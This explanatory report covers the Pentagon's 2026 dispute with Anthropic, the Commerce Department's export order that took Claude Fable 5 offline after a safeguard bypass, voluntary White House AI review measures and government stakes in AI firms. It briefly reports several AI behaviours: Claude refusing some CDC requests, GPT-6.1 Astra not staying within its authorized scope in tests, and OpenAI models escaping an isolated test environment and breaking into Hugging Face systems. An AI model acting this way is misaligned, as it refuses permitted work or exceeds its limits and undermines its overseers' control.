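The majority accepted the Pentagon's argument that no milder measure would be enough. It agreed that the Pentagon had skipped the notice the law requires, but called the error harmless because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. It also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had strongly criticized Hegseth's decision when the court heard the case in May. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, her dissent concerned whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. If it did not, the Pentagon had no power under this law to exclude the company, even if it had other sound reasons for avoiding Claude.

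### How far the two rulings conflict

The two rulings on the definition of a supply chain risk can both stand. According to Mondaq, the D.C. Circuit distinguished Lin's reasoning instead of rejecting it, because Congress used broader words in the 2018 law. A company can therefore meet the definition in the newer law without meeting the one in the older law.

The courts looked at much the same events but disagreed about whether the motive was to punish speech or to respond to a bargaining position. The timing cannot show which court was right, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the refusal and the public criticism. Lin relied on the fact that the Pentagon had tolerated the two limits for two years and praised Claude throughout. But it had been demanding their removal since the autumn, so its earlier tolerance proves little about what Hegseth would have done if Anthropic had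 refused without public criticism.

The scope of the sanctions is better evidence of retaliation. Concern about military software does not explain why agencies with no role in national security had to stop using Claude, or why contractors had to end unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin was reviewing those orders, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion from military supply, which probably made the government's explanation easier to accept.

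The courts also treated missing procedures differently. Lin refused to assume that a hearing would have been useless, since Anthropic could have used it to correct the Pentagon's mistake about access to deployed models. A supplier most needs a hearing when the official has already made up his mind, but the D.C. Circuit's approach gives a hearing the least value in that situation.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers almost every government contractor. Former defence secretary and CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

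The government opposed the petition on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly important legal question. Two days later, with the petition still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

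### The case for the Pentagon

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a programme's funding or question the official who runs it, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. If every maker of software, aircraft and satellites could forbid certain missions, the armed forces' options would depend on dozens of private policies, and officers would have to know whose model was in each system before carrying out a lawful order.

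Commanders also need equipment that behaves predictably. The maker of an AI model shapes its behaviour through training, and neither the maker nor the buyer can fully inspect the result. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. The Pentagon could cite a 2025 incident in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and nobody has shown that the refusals were malicious, but a similar refusal during an attack could lead to deaths.

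Michael was also worried because, he said, an Anthropic executive had questioned, in a conversation with another contractor, the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and nobody has identified any step it took to interfere. An official already worried about dependence on the company could still have taken the conversation as a warning.

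All this is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason for the designation. The Pentagon's best answer is that if it had only ended its own agreement with Anthropic, other companies could still have sold it products containing Claude. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded firms and that Michael's memo had not mentioned the problem. Even if the Pentagon needed a special order to deal with subcontractors, it did not need to stop the housing finance regulator from using Claude.

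### The case for the supplier

A company that can refuse a whole job can normally offer to do part of it. DuPont left the Hanford plutonium plant after the war despite the government's pleas, and Google left Project Maven. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic had also disclosed its conditions from the start, so the military could plan around them. Its position is therefore closer to a supplier's refusal than to a veto in the middle of an operation.

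Developers also know things about their products that buyers may not. Anthropic had trained and tested Claude, and its judgement that the model could not safely choose human targets deserved some weight. The government may know more about the battlefield, but it has an interest in hearing about a weapon's faults before using it. Lin cited 38 people at major AI companies who told her that the sanctions would discourage frank discussion of such faults.

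This argument works better for weapons than for surveillance. Amodei said that Claude might gather too much information, but his main complaint was that the law had not kept up with the technology. Knowing how a model works gives a company no special authority over what the law should allow. Anthropic can still decline surveillance work it considers wrong, as other businesses do with work they object to, but it is then acting on its political values and not its expertise.

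The two sides are closer on principle than their language suggests. Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, and Hegseth wanted only lawful uses. They disagreed about whether existing law was enough. A clear statute on autonomous weapons or on the mass analysis of Americans' data would settle much of the dispute, and would come from elected representatives. Until Congress passes one, an "all lawful uses" clause leaves the Pentagon to judge how to use powers that Congress granted without AI in mind.

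### What happened to Anthropic's business and to Claude

Federal agencies began dropping Claude within hours of Trump's post. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It prepared these forecasts for a lawsuit, but the government did not rebut them.

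The worst of this did not happen. Lin's March injunction suspended most of the measures after a month, and the government itself pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue grew quickly in the spring. Investors still valued the company very highly when it listed later in the year. Anthropic could therefore afford to lose military business and pay for two lawsuits. A smaller supplier with mostly government customers might have had to accept Hegseth's terms by the deadline.

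One industry source told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW in April that contractors feared losing work over past public stances rather than poor performance, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The export controls the government placed on newer models in June added to the unease.

After the injunction, the administration reportedly let employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. The exclusion under the 2018 law stayed in force, but according to Mondaq, a contractor must remove Claude only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells it to in writing, and only from work under the contract concerned. A defence company can generally keep using it elsewhere in its business. The Pentagon had set itself a deadline of 30 September,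 five days after its win in the D.C. Circuit, to end all activities involving Anthropic.

Meanwhile, other parts of the government were seeking Anthropic's help. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and gave government partners access. Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. News reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using the model while the rest of the department was under orders to remove Anthropic's products.

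The dispute also showed the Pentagon how much it had relied on a single company for AI in its classified systems. Michael said in May that it would "never again" depend on one model. With several suppliers, the Pentagon can more easily refuse a developer's conditions and has less reason to punish the developer for setting them.

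## Claude Fable 5: an export order takes a released model offline

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what the military could do with Claude. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and decided who could have Anthropic's two newest models, three days after their release. Only ten days before that, President Trump had set up a voluntary review of new AI models.

### The June executive order

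Until the spring of 2026, the Trump administration mostly let AI companies decide when to release their models. According to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026), one reason it changed course was Anthropic's Mythos, which the company itself considered too dangerous for the public. Officials drafted an executive order that would have given the government 90 days to examine a new model, but Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The White House worried that a 90-day review would make American companies less competitive, and the version Trump signed on 2 June cut it to 30 days (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*,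 2026).

The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design the review. The NSA would run classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and its director would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer could then do three things:

- ask the government whether a model it was building would count;
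- give the government access to the model for up to 30 days;
- work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would get the model early.

The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to the trusted partners, so the public could wait considerably longer than that. Many summaries wrongly say the 30 days come before public release.

The review was voluntary, so a developer could skip it without breaking the law. The order contains no penalty, and its section on frontier models expressly does not authorize a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing one. Trump would have needed a statute to impose such a requirement, and his administration did not want one. However, the order left agencies' existing legal powers untouched, including the Commerce Department's power to require export licences.

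Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order voluntary in form but said it set up a lasting system for examining models before release. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs a congressional group on AI, by contrast, worried that companies could still release powerful models as they liked (JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

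The White House discussed the resulting framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. They had reason to be, since companies would struggle to follow voluntary rules they had not seen.

### From launch to suspension, 9–12 June

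Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

The US government tested Fable before its launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company, the government, Britain's AI Security Institute and outside testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards.

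Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, then found a way around some of those safeguards, and their report reached the government. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Rozenshtein (2026) presents both Sacks's account and Anthropic's in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Effective immediately, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners living in the United States, unless they were permanent residents, and Anthropic's foreign employees.

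The order did not require Anthropic to cut off American users, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost the models without warning and had no contractual remedy. Some customers found it harder than others to switch to another model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to identify internal tools and sales platforms that sent requests to Fable automatically, and to find out which of their foreign staff could reach the model through them.

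### The legal mechanism

Export law normally works from a published list of controlled items. But under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, Commerce can also privately "inform" one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction, without first publishing a proposed rule or asking for comments. Commerce has often sent such notices to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls on access to a particular AI model.

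The order could apply to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. An American company that gives controlled technology to a foreigner in California has, for legal purposes, exported it to that person's home country.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Its legal basis has three parts, and lawyers found difficulties with each. The table draws mainly on Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

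| What Commerce had to establish | Its basis | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Export law covers the models | The 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security | Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and in 2025 it abandoned a rule that covered trained parameters |
| Using a model remotely counts as an export | The letter treats access as a "release" of the model | Commerce opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 say that remote use of software is not an export |
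| The risk justifies a worldwide requirement | Foreign military intelligence services might obtain the models | The regulation covers particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order also applied to citizens of every ally |

The second problem is the most serious. If Anthropic sent Fable's trained parameters to a foreign company, it would clearly be handing over technology. But an ordinary user only types a request and gets an answer, while the parameters stay on the servers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring remote access under export control. Its supporters evidently thought Commerce did not already have that power.

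Commerce could answer that access to a model can be as good as possessing it. A foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, and Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would be enough. The deemed-export rule does not cover programs in the form that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. If that possibility does not make sharing a program an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model one.

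Rozenshtein suggests another argument the government could make. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. An answer that helps someone build such a tool might therefore itself be controlled technology. This argument fits the actual danger better, but it would cover only dangerous answers. To justify barring foreigners from the whole model, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop those answers.

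Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left little for a court to undo.

### How dangerous was Fable?

The government feared that a foreign military or intelligence service could bypass Fable's safeguards and use abilities such as finding previously unknown software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. Sacks said the bypass had enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had prioritized keeping its product on sale over safety. But the letter did not explain the concern, and Anthropic said officials had described their evidence to it only verbally.

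Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a bypass. It added that perfect safeguards were probably impossible, and that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding would set a standard that would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

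Anthropic said government officials should be able to block unsafe models, but through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic later tested the claim about other models more thoroughly. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found all the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted the controls lifted, but other researchers could check the result, unlike the government's evidence.

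The Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both Fable's original safeguards and the improved ones. According to Anthropic, the only public source for CAISI's opinion, the center's researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, one part of the department thought highly of safeguards that another part had considered too weak to leave in service. The two judgements do not necessarily contradict each other, because a strong system can still have one serious gap.

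### What Anthropic gave up to get the models back

Both sides had reasons to settle quickly. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban on a leading model could have made customers wary of American AI in general. Anthropic had filed for a stock-market listing, and investors would have disliked the risk that the government could switch off its products at any time (Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

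On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could use it, but Fable stayed offline. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable was back online the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it says blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so users got a slightly worse product than the one the government had taken offline.

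The company also made four promises:

1. It would give government testers earlier and wider access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards, with its own staff on hand to help.
2. It would quickly tell officials about serious ways around its safeguards and about patterns of misuse.
3. It would set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and supply computing power for government tests.
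4. It would help to write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic had already been letting the government test its models for nearly two years, and before June it could have stopped cooperating with no obvious legal consequence. Lutnick said in a letter seen by Reuters that the controls had ended because Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic therefore risked losing its main product again if it stopped cooperating.

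Anthropic also started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. The proposed scale would rate a bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. Commerce had no such scale in June, when one could at least have let the two sides argue about the same questions.

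On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. Some European lawmakers said Washington's "kill switch" showed why Europe needed its own AI.

An export order also cannot recall a model once its parameters are public. On 23 July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which Moonshot planned to release as an open-weight model within days. Woodward and Rogoyski summarize the results. In one test of 41 software flaws, the best closed models took full control of the target program in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. But it did complete a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. (The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help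 from them.)

### GPT-5.6: a request instead of an order

OpenAI had shown the government its next model, GPT-5.6, before launch. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced that it would first release the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. It said it had told the government who the partners were. It delayed the full public launch. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards wider release in the following weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the arrangement "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

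OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but Commerce had taken a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier, reportedly after the competitor turned down a request. Altman could see from this what might happen if OpenAI refused, without needing a threat.

The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about the technology more generally. At first it was reasonable to suspect that the administration had singled out Anthropic, because the Pentagon had blacklisted the company, Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. The request does not explain why OpenAI was asked about a model it had not yet released, while Anthropic was ordered to withdraw one that people were already using, though Sacks would say that Anthropic had been asked too.

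### Models that companies withheld themselves

In April 2026, before the government had asked any developer to limit access to a model, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, its most capable model, only to selected organizations that could use it for cyber defence. The company reported that the model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and it wanted defenders to have time to fix them. Commerce followed much the same plan in June when it let Mythos 5 return to selected American organizations, except that officials now had to approve the list.

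In September, OpenAI went further and shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

Both decisions cost the companies sales, which is some evidence that their concern was sincere. Woodward and Rogoyski are more suspicious, because developers that need enormous investment also benefit when people believe their models are dangerously powerful. A company can have both motives. The more practical problem is that a company can reverse such a decision whenever it wants, and outsiders usually cannot examine the tests behind it.

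A model withheld from the public can still do harm. In July 2026 several OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards, escaped a test environment that the company had thought was isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A licence that applied only to release would not have prevented the break-in. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments pay too much attention to the terms of public release and too little to how companies run and contain their models.

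### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The Hugging Face attack and later incidents increased the pressure on Trump to do something. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.) Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the four layers of control that it asks of every company that trains and deploys frontier models:

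1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep it from breaking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

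The Accord asks companies to check themselves, with some outside help. It leaves the decision whether to release a model with the company and gives the government no say.

The Accord is also currently unenforceable, because it consists of voluntary commitments that are not required by any statute. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead* (2026). The Accord says only that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

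It could still have indirect legal effects. A company that publicly promises outside audits and then skips them might face a lawsuit for deceptive practices, or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission if it has misled shareholders. Customers can write the four layers into their contracts. Courts might eventually treat the layers as the standard of care, even for companies that never signed. All these remedies depend on someone discovering that a company has fallen short, and they would usually apply only after the model was in use.

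On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* points out that it is not a regulator, and the announcement gave it no new power over companies.

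But its members have considerable powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's commission, for example, can sue over deceptive practices. The group is reviewing how agencies learn about AI break-ins, bypassed safeguards and other failures, and will recommend how the government could respond better, including under existing laws (Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026)). That could mean more orders like the one in June.

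Clayton has rejected a pause in AI development and said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harms from AI. In Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he compares his approach to early aviation, where the government "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time". The comparison doesn't fit his position well, because the government regulates aviation safety through mandatory licences and certificates.

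The group has 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and the government's proper role. The White House science adviser had until late November to send Trump a draft legal definition of "super intelligence". Only Congress can adopt it, but a new definition could change which products existing AI laws cover.

### Licensing without a statute, or a necessary emergency measure?

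Congress gave Commerce the power to demand export licences, so critics of the June order slightly overstate their case when they say that the government licensed an AI model without a law that allowed it to. But Congress wrote the law to control what leaves the country, and Commerce also used it to take a product off the American market. No statute sets how safe a model must be or specifies who decides, what evidence they need or how long a suspension may last. Officials had similarly wide discretion over encryption exports in the 1990s, but Anthropic had even less idea in advance than encryption exporters did of what would satisfy officials.

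The terms of the settlement strengthen this criticism. An emergency order normally ends with the emergency, but Lutnick tied the end of this one to Anthropic's conduct with models it had not yet built. Anthropic now depends on the government's goodwill. This is much like needing a licence, though a licence usually has more precise conditions.

Defenders of the order can say that officials had no time for anything better. An ordinary rule would have taken months, and if Sacks is right, officials had already tried asking. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the order as the cautious course, stopping access first and settling the technical argument later. A needless suspension costs money and annoys customers, which is less serious than letting a hostile government get an attack tool that nobody can take back. The judge who stopped *The Progressive*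 from publishing its hydrogen bomb article in 1979 reasoned in much the same way.

This is a good argument for acting on 12 June, when officials did not know how far the bypass went and a model with Mythos's abilities was online worldwide. It is a weaker argument for the order they issued. An American criminal could have misused Fable as easily as a foreign one, but the order as written let Americans keep using it. It also barred Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. The suspension also prevented misuse by Americans, but only because Anthropic had no narrower way to comply.

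The argument also grew weaker each day the order stayed in force. Comparing Fable with the public models Anthropic named should have taken days, but Commerce kept Fable offline for two and a half weeks and never published its reasons. Just Security suggested at the time that the department could explain the threat, say what would resolve it and state whether other models had the same weakness. The department could have done this without revealing how the bypass worked.

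A law could allow a fast suspension and still limit it. For instance, it might let officials stop access for a few days on their own judgement, then require them to give the developer written reasons, get an independent test and persuade a court or a board to extend the ban. Dario Amodei had called for something broadly similar in an essay a few days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside testers found too risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

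Congress had several proposals to consider. OpenAI published a plan for a federal framework on 2 June, and at about the same time Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The narrower Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce clear authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, which would remove the best legal objection to the June order. It would not by itself set a standard for when a model is too dangerous to leave online.

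## Public ownership: stakes in AI firms and proposals to nationalize them

The Commerce Department took Claude Fable 5 offline without owning any part of Anthropic. A week before that order, on 5 June 2026, President Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that this "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). His administration already held shares in chipmakers, mining companies and quantum computing firms.

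### What the government owned by December 2026

The government publishes no single list of its holdings, so the available totals come from outside groups. The Cato Institute counted 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The Council on Foreign Relations counted 49 investments worth $30.8 billion, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang*. Both totals are rough because some of the announced deals were not final. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, wrote that nine quantum computing deals Commerce announced in a single week looked more like outlines than contracts.

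The government's largest holding is in Intel. In August 2025 it agreed to buy 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion ($20.47 a share), according to Intel. The money came from $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. By July 2026 the stake was worth $42 billion, although about a third of the shares were in escrow until Intel met certain milestones.

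The Intel stake gives the government very little control. The government has no board seat and no right to inside information, and it must vote with Intel's board on most matters. This voting requirement strengthens Intel's directors against its other shareholders, as Intel warned in a filing quoted in TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*. The government can buy another 5% at $20 a share only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business, a condition that gives Intel a reason to keep its majority.

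The government gave up some control over Intel when it took its stake. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* explains that the Commerce Department paid Intel's grants early and released the company from most of the attached obligations, as far as the law allowed. The department had been able to reclaim money if Intel failed to build its factories, and it exchanged much of that power for shares.

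The government's golden share in U.S. Steel gives it a lot of control but no direct financial stake. It obtained the share in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. U.S. Steel needs the government's consent to close plants, move its headquarters or transfer jobs abroad. Spotlight PA (2025) reported that the company's charter gives this power to Donald Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments under any other president. In an official letter, Trump delegated the power to a Commerce official and used his right to appoint one director.

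In September 2025, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, where about 800 people worked. The White House said it had blocked the plan by threatening to use the golden share's veto, according to Transport Topics, and the company kept the plant open.

The US government takes a percentage of the revenue from some of Nvidia's sales, though it owns no shares in the company. In 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell certain older AI chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue, and that December it allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in exchange for 25%. The first deal raised a legal problem because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, which lets it collect its percentage on chips that pass through the country on their way to China.

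| Company | What the government has | Financial benefit | Control over the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% of the shares | Gains if the share price rises | Very little; it votes with the board on most matters |
| U.S. Steel | A golden share | None directly | A veto over plant closures and some other decisions, and one director |
| Nvidia | A condition on export licences | A cut of some sales to China | No votes, but it decides whether the chips may go to China |

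### How Jensen Huang got his job back

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, after reports of extramarital affairs. One was with an executive at a Singapore-based company whom US officials suspected of spying for China, which Beijing denied. On 17 November the chairman of Nvidia's board told investors that the company did not intend to reinstate him. Six days later the directors voted unanimously to do so, and the shares rose by more than 31% that day.

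Trump, Vice President JD Vance and other officials spent the weekend before the vote lobbying the board. They told directors that Huang was not the target of a Justice Department investigation and that the administration would not object to his return, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*. Trump told The Wall Street Journal that he had also assured the board that the government would not punish Nvidia for possible violations of export controls or securities laws if it rehired Huang. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," he said in an interview quoted in WSB Radio's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

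Trump may have exaggerated his role in Huang's reinstatement. The board was already telling the White House privately that it was seriously considering Huang's return, and the fall in the share price gave it a strong commercial reason to bring him back. But Mollman reports in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that Nvidia said its directors had relied on senior officials' assurances that Huang posed no national security risk.

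No ordinary shareholder could have given those assurances. The government could influence Nvidia without owning any of it, because it investigates companies and controls their exports. Before the government agreed to buy any shares in Intel, Trump had put similar pressure on that company by calling for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. He dropped the demand after meeting Tan.

Trump also reported personal holdings in Nvidia worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, according to WFTV's *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*. The White House said that outside institutions managed his portfolio by copying market indexes, and that he could not influence what they bought.

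The government might still buy a stake in Nvidia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in August 2025 that this was not "on the table" because Nvidia did not need financial support (Quartz, *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal*). On the day Huang returned, Trump said he would have loved a stake but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. A day later he said it was "probably not too late" (Mint, *Maybe I should do it*), and Semafor then reported that he was considering it.

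Buying 10% of Nvidia would have cost the government about $400 billion, based on roughly 24 billion shares at the $165.05 they reached on the day of Huang's return. That is about 13 times the $30.8 billion the government had announced for all 49 investments in the Council on Foreign Relations' count. The government would therefore probably have to get the shares as part of a bargain over something Nvidia wanted, such as export licences.

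### Altman's 5% and Sanders' 50%

OpenAI's Sam Altman first suggested a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025. By July 2026 he was proposing that the government hold 5% of each leading American AI developer through a public investment vehicle, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). He argued that this was the best way to let the public share in the gains from AI. OpenAI also had more immediate reasons to want good relations with the administration, since the government had just taken a competitor's models offline and asked OpenAI to delay one of its own.

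Trump's officials disagreed about what to do with any shares. Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, a new investment account for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to Semafor. Most of the industry opposed government stakes, and executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic. Anthropic was exploring a "digital dividend", which would pay Americans out of taxes on AI companies without changing who owns them (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's Sam Altman proposes giving Trump administration 5% equity stake*).

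Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would go much further, letting the government take 50% of the largest AI companies. Sanders wanted public control as well as a share of the money. He said this would spread the wealth from AI and also "block oligarch decisions that harm the American people", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *America, the Hedge Fund* (2026).

At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a five per cent stake in the company would have been worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for every American. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Semafor that he expected no normal dividends from AI companies for a very long time, so the fund would have had to sell shares to pay anything out.

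If every share had one vote, the government would have had 5% of the votes. To win a simple majority, it would have needed just over 47% of the remaining votes. Its stake might have mattered in a close vote between other shareholders, but it would not have let the government decide anything by itself.

The government would probably have had even less influence than this. Under terms like those of its Intel stake, it would usually have had to vote with the board. OpenAI's non-profit foundation has the right to appoint the company's directors, so ordinary shareholders have little say over who runs it. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes because most of his shares carry ten votes each. A 5% stake in Meta's ordinary shares would give the government only about 2% of the votes.

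Half of OpenAI would have been worth $426 billion. With half the votes, the government could have blocked any proposal that needed a majority of shareholders. But shareholders do not normally vote on whether to release a model or which customers may use it, so even Sanders' plan would need to give the government board seats or a veto. A golden share that covered releases would give the government more say over deployment than 5% of the ordinary shares.

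Ownership could also make the government a less reliable regulator. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that a referee should not have a stake in the teams. If the government had owned part of Anthropic in June 2026, the export order would have put the value of its shares at risk, and officials might have hesitated even if the danger was serious. They might also have been tempted to restrict one of Anthropic's competitors.

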